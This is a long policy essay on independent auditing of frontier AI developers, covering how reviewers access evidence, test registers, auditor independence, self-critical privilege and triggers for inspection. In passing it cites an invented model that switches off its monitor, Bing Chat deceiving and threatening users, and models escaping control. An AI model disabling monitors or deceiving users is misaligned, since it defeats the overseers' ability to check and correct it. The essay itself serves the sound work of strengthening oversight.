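Shlegeris also asks whether a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report doesn't state. He calls this practice "evidence-laundering", a term he doesn't mean as an insult and plans to replace. A reviewer would be laundering evidence by reporting that the private evidence was reassuring, but not by reporting that Larkfield's model switched off the monitor in 6 of 200 runs. Readers of the second report would know what the reviewer was asking them to believe, even if they couldn't see the logs. The hidden facts may belong to the company, as in METR's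 sabotage reviews, or to the evaluator, which may keep its test questions secret.

Companies are less willing to share secrets with a reviewer who will use them to rank companies against each other. Shlegeris therefore thinks a reviewer may have to choose between informing people about the overall risk and pressuring the worst-performing company.

### What readers can infer from "it looks sound"

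Suppose a reviewer writes, "We saw the private evidence and it looks sound." Readers learn only that the reviewer saw some evidence and had no objection they were willing and able to publish. They can't tell whether the reviewer saw everything, who chose the documents, or whether the evidence was strong or merely had no obvious faults.

The value of a reviewer's endorsement depends on how often the reviewer would also endorse faulty evidence. Suppose a reader thinks the evidence is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If the reviewer would endorse sound evidence 90 per cent of the time and faulty evidence 30 per cent of the time, an endorsement should make the reader 75 per cent confident that the evidence is sound (0.9 ÷ 1.2). If the reviewer sees only a file that the developer has picked and would endorse faulty evidence 80 per cent of the time, that confidence should be only about 53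 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.7). These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer's freedom to choose what it examines and to publish criticism matters as much as its expertise.

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to give readers enough information to make this judgement. A report should state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and anything the auditor left out or could not see. The board, the relevant executives and sometimes a regulator would receive the full version. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* goes further and argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default, so that others can judge the quality and limits of a test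 and repeat it where feasible.

A reviewer must also decide what to conclude when a company refuses to show something. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference if the company has no good reason for refusing, as financial auditors do. Shlegeris argues that if the reviewer makes its best guess, a company that is doing unusually badly gains by hiding the evidence, but if the reviewer assumes the worst, the company can tell its staff that the reviewer is uninformed. When the ratings project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible. A reviewer could publish its best estimate alongside a list of what the company withheld. This would make the estimate easier to defend, but a company would still benefit from hiding damaging evidence.

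### Ways to show the evidence

The simplest method is to let reviewers read documents at the developer's offices, on devices the company controls. Companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean rooms" to share commercial secrets. This prevents reviewers from taking files away and leaking them, but the company can still leave out files it doesn't want them to read. Even a complete set of documents can mislead. The Frontier Model Forum warns that documents describe how a safeguard should work, not necessarily how it works in practice.

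Some material may be too sensitive for the whole team to read. One or two members can read it under a stricter nondisclosure agreement, or the developer can divide it so that no single reviewer sees it all. Reviewers who each see only part of it may miss a contradiction. If one person reads Larkfield's training data and another reads its test results, neither may realise that the model was trained on the test questions, which would make its good behaviour in the test meaningless.

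An AI system could read records that no outsider may see and give the reviewer a summary that leaves out the secrets. But the summary might omit an odd detail that nobody thought to ask about, or the developer might choose or instruct the model in ways that favour the company. OpenAI's investigators faced a version of this problem when they relied on one of the company's own models to read its transcripts. A reviewer with clearance should compare a random sample of summaries with the originals. This would expose frequent distortions but could easily miss a single crucial one.

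#### Protecting the model and the tests

Running new tests is harder than reading old results because both sides have secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs information the other wants to hide. The developer wants to protect the model's weights and design, while the evaluator wants to protect its test questions because a developer that saw them could train the model to answer them well.

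They compare this with the Volkswagen scandal. The company's cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the pollution controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. Evaluators mostly send their questions through the developer's servers and have to trust the developer not to record them. For this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully secret set.

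A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, could run an evaluator's questions on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried the idea with software from OpenMined, but only on small models outside commercial use. One demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe could run only standard benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a later pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

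A zero-knowledge proof mathematically proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer might use one to prove that a score came from a particular model. But the auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues examined let the developer see the whole audit, and zero-knowledge proofs still take too much computing for routine use on large models. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides must trust the intermediary.

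These methods can't stop a developer from submitting a better-behaved model than the one it sells. To guard against that, the developer could publish a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of each version, so that an auditor can check that the tested model is the one being sold. The auditor would then know that the test ran correctly on the right model, but not whether it was a good test.

Keeping a test secret from the developer can also make the test worse. After an early evaluation by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can share what it knows about the model without seeing the questions.

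#### Redactions and interviews

A reviewer who has read the full report can say publicly whether each redaction was justified and whether it affected the conclusion. This catches a company that labels an embarrassing paragraph a trade secret, but not one that left the paragraph out of the full report.

The access appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists staff interviews, casual conversations, observation of meetings, and walkthroughs in which an auditor follows a process from start to finish. A reviewer should choose whom to interview from the organisation chart, because managers might offer only well-prepared employees. Some staff may still be afraid to talk. Others will be sincerely mistaken, such as an engineer who believes a filter is running when it isn't, and their sincerity can make them very persuasive.

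### Testing a claim that no test crossed the threshold

Most of these methods make it safer for a developer to show evidence but do much less to reveal what the developer has left out. Suppose Larkfield announces that no internal test of its next model crossed a danger threshold, and gives a reviewer a file on 196 tests, all below the threshold. It ran 200 tests, and at least one of the missing four crossed the threshold. The reviewer could check the whole file, find no errors, and confirm a false statement.

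The reviewer should ask for the full test register, which lists every test anyone started, including those staff abandoned or repeated. If the register and the report both number each test, comparing them will expose all four omissions. But safety reports often group results, for example by saying that the hacking tests stayed below the threshold. The reviewer then has to open each test's logs to work out whether the grouped result includes it, and may have time to check only 50.

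If the reviewer picks those 50 at random from the register of 200, the chance of missing all four omitted tests is

150/200 × 149/199 × 148/198 × 147/197 ≈ 0.31.

Each fraction is the chance that one more omitted test falls among the 150 that the reviewer didn't pick. The reviewer therefore has about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one omitted test. The reviewer couldn't find any by sampling Larkfield's own file, however large the sample, because the omitted tests aren't in it.

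Finding no omissions in a sample of 50 gives only modest reassurance. The reviewer would need to examine 105 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the four omissions, and if Larkfield had omitted only one test, a sample of 50 would catch it a quarter of the time. But finding a single omission would prove the file incomplete and justify checking all 200 tests. The reviewer should also choose some tests deliberately, such as those that staff stopped early or reran after a bad result.

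Larkfield must hand over the register before it learns which tests the reviewer will pick. Larkfield might have removed the four tests from the register too, so the reviewer also needs records that other people keep for other purposes.

| Record | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Chip-use records, logs of requests to the model, invoices from outside testers | Whether every test appears in the register |
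| Raw logs and scoring rules | Whether the reported score is right |
| The threshold and its edit history | Whether anyone moved the line after seeing a result |
| Model version numbers | Whether Larkfield tested the model it is releasing |
| Testers' instructions and tools | Whether they tried hard enough to draw out the dangerous ability |
| Approval emails and escalation messages | Who knew about a bad result, and what they did |

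The reviewer would pick entries at random from the chip-use records and look for the matching tests in the register. Financial auditors do much the same when they start from delivery notes and check that each sale appears in the accounts. A short test may leave little trace in the chip records, so interviews remain useful.

The reviewer could check accuracy by rerunning the tests that came closest to the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model's score can change with small changes in wording and from one run to the next, so a slightly different result doesn't prove that Larkfield lied.

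Larkfield's lawyers may have commissioned two of the missing tests, and the company might claim that the results are privileged, as Workday did with its bias tests. Larkfield could still enter the tests in the register with a date, a model version and the name of the person who requested them. The reviewer should then refuse to confirm Larkfield's statement as written, but could say that none of the tests it examined crossed the threshold and that the company had withheld two.

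Even if the statement is true, the model may not be safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses it

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) explains that the assurance a review provides depends partly on who decides which systems it covers, what the reviewers may ask, and how much they disclose. A developer that hires its own auditor can influence all three decisions without asking for a favourable result.

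Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings and that lead auditors must own no shares in the developer. They also propose that people who move between auditors and developers should observe a cooling-off period, although a recent employee might help with a narrow technical task. An audit firm should also avoid relying on one client for much of its income. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, but AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers.

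The paper acknowledges that a fixed fee isn't enough, because the auditor will want to be hired again. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* gives the standard warning, which is the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to another. The government had certified the agencies, much as it would license the verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

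Charities already fund much independent assessment work, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls their money unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry because the forum is the developers' own body. A regulator could instead run the fund and finance it with a levy, though evaluators might then come under political pressure.

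Insurers could also pay, an idea Brundage and colleagues like because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. They have some stake in it. The AI Underwriting Company helps to fund AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, and two of the company's staff are among the paper's authors. Insurers would be most useful for ordinary losses. They have less reason to study a catastrophe that would cost far more than any policy would pay, and some have started to exclude harm from AI altogether.

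The paper doesn't choose between these models because there is little evidence on how well they work. Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. Banks had power over the rating agencies because they could switch to another agency. If a public body had assigned an agency to each package of loans, the banks could have paid the same fees and had much less influence.

### Supervising the auditors

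Someone also has to check the auditors' work. After the accounting scandal at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could accredit auditors, fine them or revoke their credentials. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. To keep the body independent, they recommend that many of its board members come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and that several governments share the power to appoint them.

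In September 2026, California's governor signed one law on standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to advise on what counts as an adequate audit and whether evaluators should have to work inside the leading developers. A registry alone won't remove evaluators' conflicts of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind both laws, warned that evaluators can have such a conflict when they sign contracts with the companies they examine.

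Scholl doubts that supervision will be strict enough. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Rating agencies could also expect any punishment to come years after they had collected their fees. Regular inspections would shorten the delay, because a supervisor could find a careless audit before the model harmed anyone.

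The shortage of firms would be harder to fix. If only two or three organisations can assess the risk of biological weapons, a supervisor will hesitate to close one of them, so the supervisor would need smaller penalties, such as barring an individual auditor or making the firm repeat the work at its own expense.

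## Should inspection be routine, even without signs of deceit?

Audits cost money and take up staff time, so anyone who wants them to be routine has to explain why a developer should open its files when nobody suspects it of anything. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. If a frontier model goes badly wrong, much of the harm falls on people outside the company.
2. Those people can't judge the danger from what the company publishes.
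3. The company gains from a favourable account of its own model.
4. Independent reviewers can see more than the public without exposing the company's secrets.
5. Reviewers should therefore inspect developers regularly, without waiting for evidence of deceit.

### Do the premises hold?

Outsiders bear much of the risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that some of it arises while a company is still developing a model, because the model could escape control or be stolen. It could then harm people who had never used it. The developer would also suffer, through lawsuits and lost customers, but it can't pay out more than it owns.

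There is also good evidence that published reports leave readers unable to judge the danger. In mid-2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't explain how they got from their test results to the conclusion that their models weren't too dangerous. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, which looks more like evidence of danger than of safety. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't say how it had decided this or what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance.

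The scores may also understate what a model can do, because models do worse when testers give them poor tools or only one attempt. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Google DeepMind raised its own score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. AI Lab Watch admits it chose unfavourable examples, because the public lacks the information for a systematic analysis.

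Developers could fix part of this by publishing more. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares companies' reports with a reporting standard, recommends more transparency where reporting is still limited. Outside evaluators' reports have similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. But Brundage and colleagues point out that even a very full report can't show readers whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

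*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses Microsoft's Bing Chat to show why companies stay quiet. In 2023 the chatbot sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. Such a report would have helped other researchers but not Microsoft's image. A company can also give a flattering account without being dishonest, because companies find it hard to know how well their own models perform, as Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* notes. That is a reason to inspect companies nobody suspects, since inspectors who come only when they suspect a lie will miss honest mistakes.

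METR's reviews at Anthropic support the claim that outsiders can read a nearly complete assessment without revealing confidential information. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their networks.

Someone could accept all four premises and still want evidence of a problem before the law requires inspection. In response, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They argue that ignorance of the risks can be a good reason to delay a ban, but is a reason to hurry with rules that produce information. They regard the downside of one such rule, a duty to register large models, as practically negligible. That may be true of registration,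 but a thorough audit can cost more than $1 million.

METR's 2025 review better supports routine inspection. METR's questions led Anthropic to discover that it had been wrong about its own training methods, though nobody had accused the company of deceit. If METR had needed evidence of deceit to begin, it would not have asked those questions.

### The candour objection

Routine inspection might make engineers less candid in the safety files. An engineer who knows that outsiders will read the file may leave out a doubt, or send it to a lawyer and mark it privileged. The inspector would then see a file without the doubt, and the company's own managers might never learn of it.

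Some lawyers already advise companies to be careful about such records. Eichen and colleagues observe that proper adversarial testing leaves a long paper trail, and that a company has a reason not to create one if an opponent could use it to show that the company knew of a flaw and failed to act. Lawyers who have run the tests consider it safest to disclose nothing, or as little as possible, to regulators or the public.

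Casper and colleagues explain how a written warning can make a company both more careful and more secretive. Suppose Larkfield's head of testing emails the managers that a safety filter keeps failing. If a customer later sues, the email proves the managers knew, and a jury is more likely to find Larkfield liable. Because the managers can foresee this, they have a strong reason to repair the filter as soon as they read the email, but also a reason to tell their engineers to stop sending such emails.

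The paper calls the pressure to act the "7D effect", short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". To illustrate the pressure to keep quiet, it quotes a legal advice article about an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault, which may implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". It also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests and cost estimates helped persuade a California jury to award $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

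Routine inspection could make a company more careful or more secretive, depending largely on whether it can choose not to put its risk assessments in writing. Casper and colleagues would remove much of that choice by requiring developers to record and report these assessments and to give the authorities unredacted copies. They would also let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors, so that sparse records would count against the company. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined gave courts the power to make that comparison.

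This would work better for test logs than for informal judgments, because a law can require Larkfield to log every test but can't make an engineer write down a hunch that the filter is about to fail.

Whether inspection makes staff guarded also depends largely on who reads the file. A plaintiff can already demand most of a safety file, so an engineer who worries about lawsuits has a reason to be guarded even without inspectors. That engineer has less to fear from a reviewer who has promised secrecy than from an opponent's lawyer. But a reviewer might publish a criticism that prompts a lawsuit, so inspection could still make some staff more cautious about what they write.

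### A privilege for self-criticism

American judges have considered the candour objection for more than fifty years. It succeeded in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc* (1970), a malpractice suit in Washington, D.C., over a patient's death. The plaintiff wanted the minutes of meetings at which doctors had reviewed the case. Judge Corcoran refused, reasoning that doctors can't criticise each other constructively if they fear that a lawyer will quote them in a malpractice suit. A plaintiff could still get the minutes by showing exceptional need. This qualified protection became known as the self-critical analysis privilege.

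Corcoran also predicted that disclosure would end such meetings. But the hospital had to hold them to keep its accreditation, so the doctors would more likely have kept meeting and said less.

According to a later opinion in an environmental case, printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1995), a company without such a privilege must either investigate a danger and create a record that incriminates it, or avoid making a record and perhaps leave the public exposed.

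Other courts have been less sympathetic. In the Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the first mate of a cruise ship had hurt his back in a fall, which he blamed on oil leaking from a mooring fitting. The company refused to hand over most of the minutes of the ship's safety committee, and a jury found that it had not been negligent. The appeals court ordered it to produce the minutes and granted a new trial. The court reasoned that companies will rarely give up routine safety reviews for fear that an opponent might read them, since they want to avoid lawsuits and keep their customers. Carmakers had kept testing their cars even after *Grimshaw*, in which Ford's crash tests were used as evidence against it.

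The carmakers kept testing, but their example doesn't show that engineers stayed as frank as before. The court's better argument was that the minutes were valuable evidence, because they could show what the company knew about the leak, whether it thought the leak was dangerous, and whether it had sent anyone to repair it. An outside reviewer would want to know the same things about Larkfield's filter.

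The Ninth Circuit was more open to protecting investigations carried out after an accident. It thought disclosure was more likely to discourage these investigations than routine reviews, and it didn't disagree with an earlier ruling that protected the opinions and recommendations in a railway accident report. It also suggested that it might be unfair to make a company give its opponent damaging assessments that the government had forced it to write. The cruise line had reviewed its safety voluntarily, but a law requiring AI risk assessments would invite this complaint. Lawmakers could address it by letting inspectors read the compulsory assessment and restricting its use in private lawsuits, though that would make it harder for injured customers to win.

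Most federal appeals courts have refused to recognise the self-critical analysis privilege wholesale, according to Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*. The D.C. Circuit held in 1980 that the privilege doesn't apply when a government agency seeks the documents, so a developer could hardly use it to keep out a regulator.

### Environmental audits

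Many American states passed laws to give companies the kind of protection that most courts had refused. Some companies had checked their own compliance with pollution rules, found violations that regulators might never have detected, and faced large fines for them. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) mentions the well-known case of Coors in Colorado. The laws can grant privilege, which keeps a company's self-audit out of legal proceedings, or immunity, which spares the company penalties for violations it finds and reports. Oregon passed a privilege law in 1993, according to a federal list, *State Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws & Self-Disclosure Laws and Policies*, and by the late 1990s more than 20 states had laws of this type.

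*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) explains that the privilege doesn't cover information that also appears in a report the law requires, and that it typically lapses if the company fails to correct the violation diligently.

Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws Have No Impact*, describe a survey of 988 factories in more than 30 states.

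| State had | Factories auditing four years earlier | Factories auditing at the time of the survey | Auditing factories that had disclosed a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege or immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| Audit policy only | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

The differences in auditing rates were not statistically significant. Stoner and Miller worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opposed these laws and paid for the study, but the agency didn't write the questions or conduct the interviews. Only 41 per cent of the factories approached took part, and those with something to hide may have been less willing to answer.

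Ninety per cent said that measuring compliance, and finding and correcting violations before inspectors did, were very important reasons to audit. The EPA used this motive in 1996, when it wrote to 22 Midwestern steel mills to announce that inspections would begin the next year. It offered lower penalties for violations the mills found and reported themselves, and twelve mills came forward. Routine inspection might likewise encourage AI developers to examine their own models more closely.

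Factories that didn't audit gave some support to the candour objection. Even in states with an audit law, 47 per cent of them cited the fear that a regulator might obtain the report and use it against them, so the laws don't seem to have removed that fear.

Later studies disagree about how privilege and immunity laws affect pollution. *Fostering Regulatory Compliance* (Khanna and Widyawati, 2011) studied facilities of large American companies and found that these laws had no significant effect on whether facilities audited themselves, and that facilities under a privilege law complied less well with the Clean Air Act. Past inspections and the threat of liability made auditing more likely. *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013) used state-level industry data from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege tended to reduce toxic pollution. The 2008 version of that study found that sweeping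 immunity increased it.

Guerrero and Innes's model helps to explain how privilege could have either effect. A company audits itself if

i + J_S ≤ J_N,

where i is the cost of running the audits, J_S is what the company expects to spend on prevention and penalties if it audits and reports what it finds, and J_N is what it expects to spend if it doesn't audit. Privilege lowers J_S, because inspectors can't use the audit as a guide to how careless the company has been. More companies then audit, but those that do have less to fear from carelessness and may spend less on prevention. The theory alone can't settle which effect is larger.

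The two studies also measured different things. One counted Clean Air Act violations, which can be a matter of paperwork, while Guerrero and Innes measured emissions. But Guerrero and Innes inferred that privilege worked by encouraging audits, and both studies that looked at auditing directly found no such effect. On balance, the evidence gives little reason to think that companies need a privilege before they will audit themselves.

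The survey is weaker evidence of how frank the audits are, because it counted them without measuring what doubts staff left out. That gap matters more for AI. An environmental inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, but an outsider studying how a model behaved in training depends heavily on the developer's records.

### Hospitals and aviation

In 2005, Congress gave American hospitals broader protection for information about harm to patients that they send to specialist organisations for analysis. The law makes this information privileged and confidential, according to *Patient Safety Organization Information*, a government guide from AHRQ. The protection doesn't cover a patient's ordinary medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what treatment the hospital gave.

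*The Patient Safety Organization Program*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that the scheme had helped some hospitals but had fallen short nationally. Continuing doubts about the legal protection made some hospitals reluctant to share data.

Hospitals also miss much of the harm they cause. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the HHS inspector general searched hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems for cases of harm it had identified itself. The hospitals had missed 49 per cent, compared with 86 per cent in a 2012 report, according to TechTarget. Among other reasons, hospitals said that staff sometimes couldn't distinguish the harm from the patient's illness, and that in other cases the hospital had no procedure for reporting it (OR Manager, 2025).

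Legal duties to report didn't solve the problem either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, in a small sample, hospitals reported only 5 of 15 events that federal or state rules required them to report to outside bodies. The inspector general could measure these failures because it had independent evidence of the harm. Confidentiality may make nurses more willing to report mistakes, but it doesn't help them notice mistakes.

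American aviation combines confidential reporting with compulsory inspection. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

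NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to warn of hazards. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how often a mistake happens, and their effect on safety is hard to separate from that of better aircraft and training. The scheme protects the person who reports, but FAA inspectors can still examine the airline's maintenance records. An AI law could likewise protect engineers who report a mistake promptly while still giving inspectors the test logs.

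The candour objection is therefore a good reason to protect the people who write assessments, and perhaps to limit how opponents can use post-accident analysis. It's a much weaker reason to keep inspectors away from routine safety records, because companies have many other reasons to make them.

### Leaks and false reassurance

Every additional reader of a safety file is another person a spy could bribe or hack. A firm that audited several developers would be an especially attractive target because it might hold all their secrets. Secure reading rooms reduce this danger, and most reviewers don't need a copy of the model's weights. If at least 200 Anthropic employees can read an unredacted risk report, five carefully vetted reviewers would be a small addition. The few pages that describe how to defeat a safeguard carry more risk, but most reviewers don't need to read them.

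An inspection can also make people feel safer than they should. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron every year and approved accounts that hid much of its debt. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, which gave it a strong reason not to offend its client. In October 2001, as regulators began to investigate, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. One of its lawyers also suggested editing a memo to remove words that might show the firm had thought an Enron announcement was misleading. Enron went bankrupt that December. Investors might have been more careful if nobody had audited the accounts.

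Andersen's failure shows that routine access isn't enough if the inspector depends on the client's fees. AI inspectors' methods are also immature. José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who has worked on evaluating AI, told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that "the science of evaluation is non-existent". Even if a reviewer states its doubts clearly, busy customers may notice only that the model passed.

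### Evaluators who depend on developers

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations* argues that outside evaluators have become subordinate to the companies they test. Its author advises the campaign group ControlAI and wants a ban on superintelligence. Developers decide when evaluators get access and on what terms, and people inside evaluation organisations have told the author that they can't criticise the companies publicly without losing access. Many evaluators used to work for the developers. As far as the author knew, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to delay or restrict a model.

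The essay also objects that evaluation puts the burden of proof on outsiders, because developers carry on unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. It argues that developers should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone.

Readers of the essay replied that some AI laws already exist, that a legislature can more easily require outside testing when competent testers are already working, and that other regulators also recruit from the industries they supervise because expertise is rare. These replies are fair but don't address the complaint about access. A legal right of entry would resolve much of it, because a developer could no longer punish a critical reviewer by shutting it out. The essay is therefore a better argument against voluntary inspection than against routine inspection by law. Shifting the burden of proof would also require inspectors, since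 someone would have to check the developer's proof.

### Small firms and political misuse

The cost of an audit doesn't fall in proportion to a developer's size. A basic audit at $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, would cost 0.12 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 12 per cent for one that earns $5 million. Casper and colleagues answer complaints about the burden by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do much of what the paper proposes, but those promises don't reduce the burden on a start-up.

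Most bills exempt companies below a minimum revenue or amount of computing power. These are rough measures of danger, and a small firm could release a model that helps people build weapons. A government could pay for a narrow test in such cases. It could also offer small firms a period of leniency, as the EPA did with Missouri's stone-crushing companies, many of which had never done the required emissions tests. Forty-five companies reported violations and paid an average penalty of about $20,000, well below the usual level.

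Governments might also abuse a right to inspect. Officials could harass a developer that had criticised them, pass its secrets to a favoured competitor, or use safety findings to demand changes in what a model says about politics. Casper and colleagues respond to a related fear, that collecting information will lead to heavier regulation. They argue that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from knowledge. This is a good answer to the fear of stricter rules, but it doesn't address abuse by vindictive officials.

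A fixed schedule gives developers some protection, because an official who must inspect every large developer each year can't single one out by announcing a suspicion. The law could also limit inspectors to listed safety questions and let a developer go to court if inspectors went beyond them. These limits would do little to restrain a government that ignored its own courts.

### Routine access to legal advice

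The case for routine inspection applies to the facts and technical judgements in a safety file, which inspectors can usually assess without reading the lawyers' advice.

The candour objection is also much stronger for legal advice. Larkfield has to test its models to make products that work, but its managers don't have to ask a lawyer whether a failed test is reportable. If they expected an inspector to read the answer, some would ask by telephone and others wouldn't ask at all. Larkfield might then fail to report something its lawyer would have told it to report. Sharing the advice would also put the privilege at risk in later lawsuits.

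A developer shouldn't be able to exploit an exemption for legal advice by sending its worst results to the legal department. An inspection law could require every safety test to appear in the register, whoever ordered it, and the developer to give inspectors the raw results even if its lawyers had chosen the test. After the *Workday* ruling, the law would have to make this explicit and specify whether the developer could still withhold those results from an opponent in court.

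## What evidence of untrustworthiness should justify inspection?

Scheduled inspections would still leave gaps. An inspector on a yearly visit works through a fixed list of questions, and a model may escape its test environment the week after. In most places no law requires scheduled visits, so an official needs a reason to inspect a developer. The reason people usually suggest is that the developer has shown itself untrustworthy.

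### Dishonesty, incompetence and broken commitments

Untrustworthiness covers three separate faults. A developer is dishonest if it says something important about safety that it knows is false, or leaves something out in order to mislead. It is incompetent if it believes its claims but lacks the skill or systems to check whether they are true. It breaks a commitment if it fails to do what it promised, even if this misleads nobody.

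The same event can be evidence of dishonesty, bad management or a broken promise. Larkfield, the invented developer, published a summary that omitted the six tests in which its model switched off the monitor. If the managers knew about these failures and hid them, Larkfield was dishonest. If the person who wrote the summary never received the spreadsheet with the results, Larkfield was badly run. If Larkfield had promised to report every test, it broke that promise whatever its managers knew.

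An inspector should ask for different evidence depending on the suspected fault. To catch dishonesty, the inspector needs records that managers couldn't easily alter, such as records of chip use. Rerunning the tests and checking that the safeguards work is more useful for catching incompetence, and honest staff will usually help. Proving that a developer broke a commitment may require only the text of the commitment and a few dated documents.

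A promise must also be specific enough for outsiders to show that the developer broke it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expected its guidelines to change, so a breach would be hard to prove. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and EU law in mind, is firmer, but it covers internally used models only in some cases. Anyone who alleges a breach involving an experimental model must first show that the framework applied to it.

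### Ranking the triggers

The table ranks six possible triggers by how much each would prove about the developer, starting with the strongest.

| Trigger | Fault it points to | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Internal records contradict a public statement | Dishonesty or incompetence | The author never saw the record, or the record itself was wrong |
| The developer breached its own safety policy | Broken commitment | The policy didn't cover this model, or someone with authority approved an exception |
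| It failed to disclose a serious incident | Incompetence, or dishonesty if managers knew | It hadn't noticed the incident, or was warning the victims first |
| It silenced staff | Dishonesty | The employee really did leak a trade secret |
| It claimed too much privilege | Dishonesty or carelessness, at least in litigation | The lawyers had thousands of documents, little time and unsettled law |
| It refused reasonable access | Very little by itself | It worried about security or cost, or distrusted that reviewer |

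A contradiction between a company's statement and the record ranks first because an official can compare the two and then only has to ask why they differ. A policy breach can be equally easy to establish, but many breaches are trivial, such as a form filed late. The ranking doesn't measure urgency. An undisclosed incident may need the fastest response, because the danger may be continuing even if the company has been honest.

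Proof that a company had silenced staff to hide a danger would be among the strongest grounds for inspection, but the motive is usually disputed, especially after a dismissal. Contract terms that apply to all staff are better evidence because one employee's misconduct can't explain them. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI required all departing employees to promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned.

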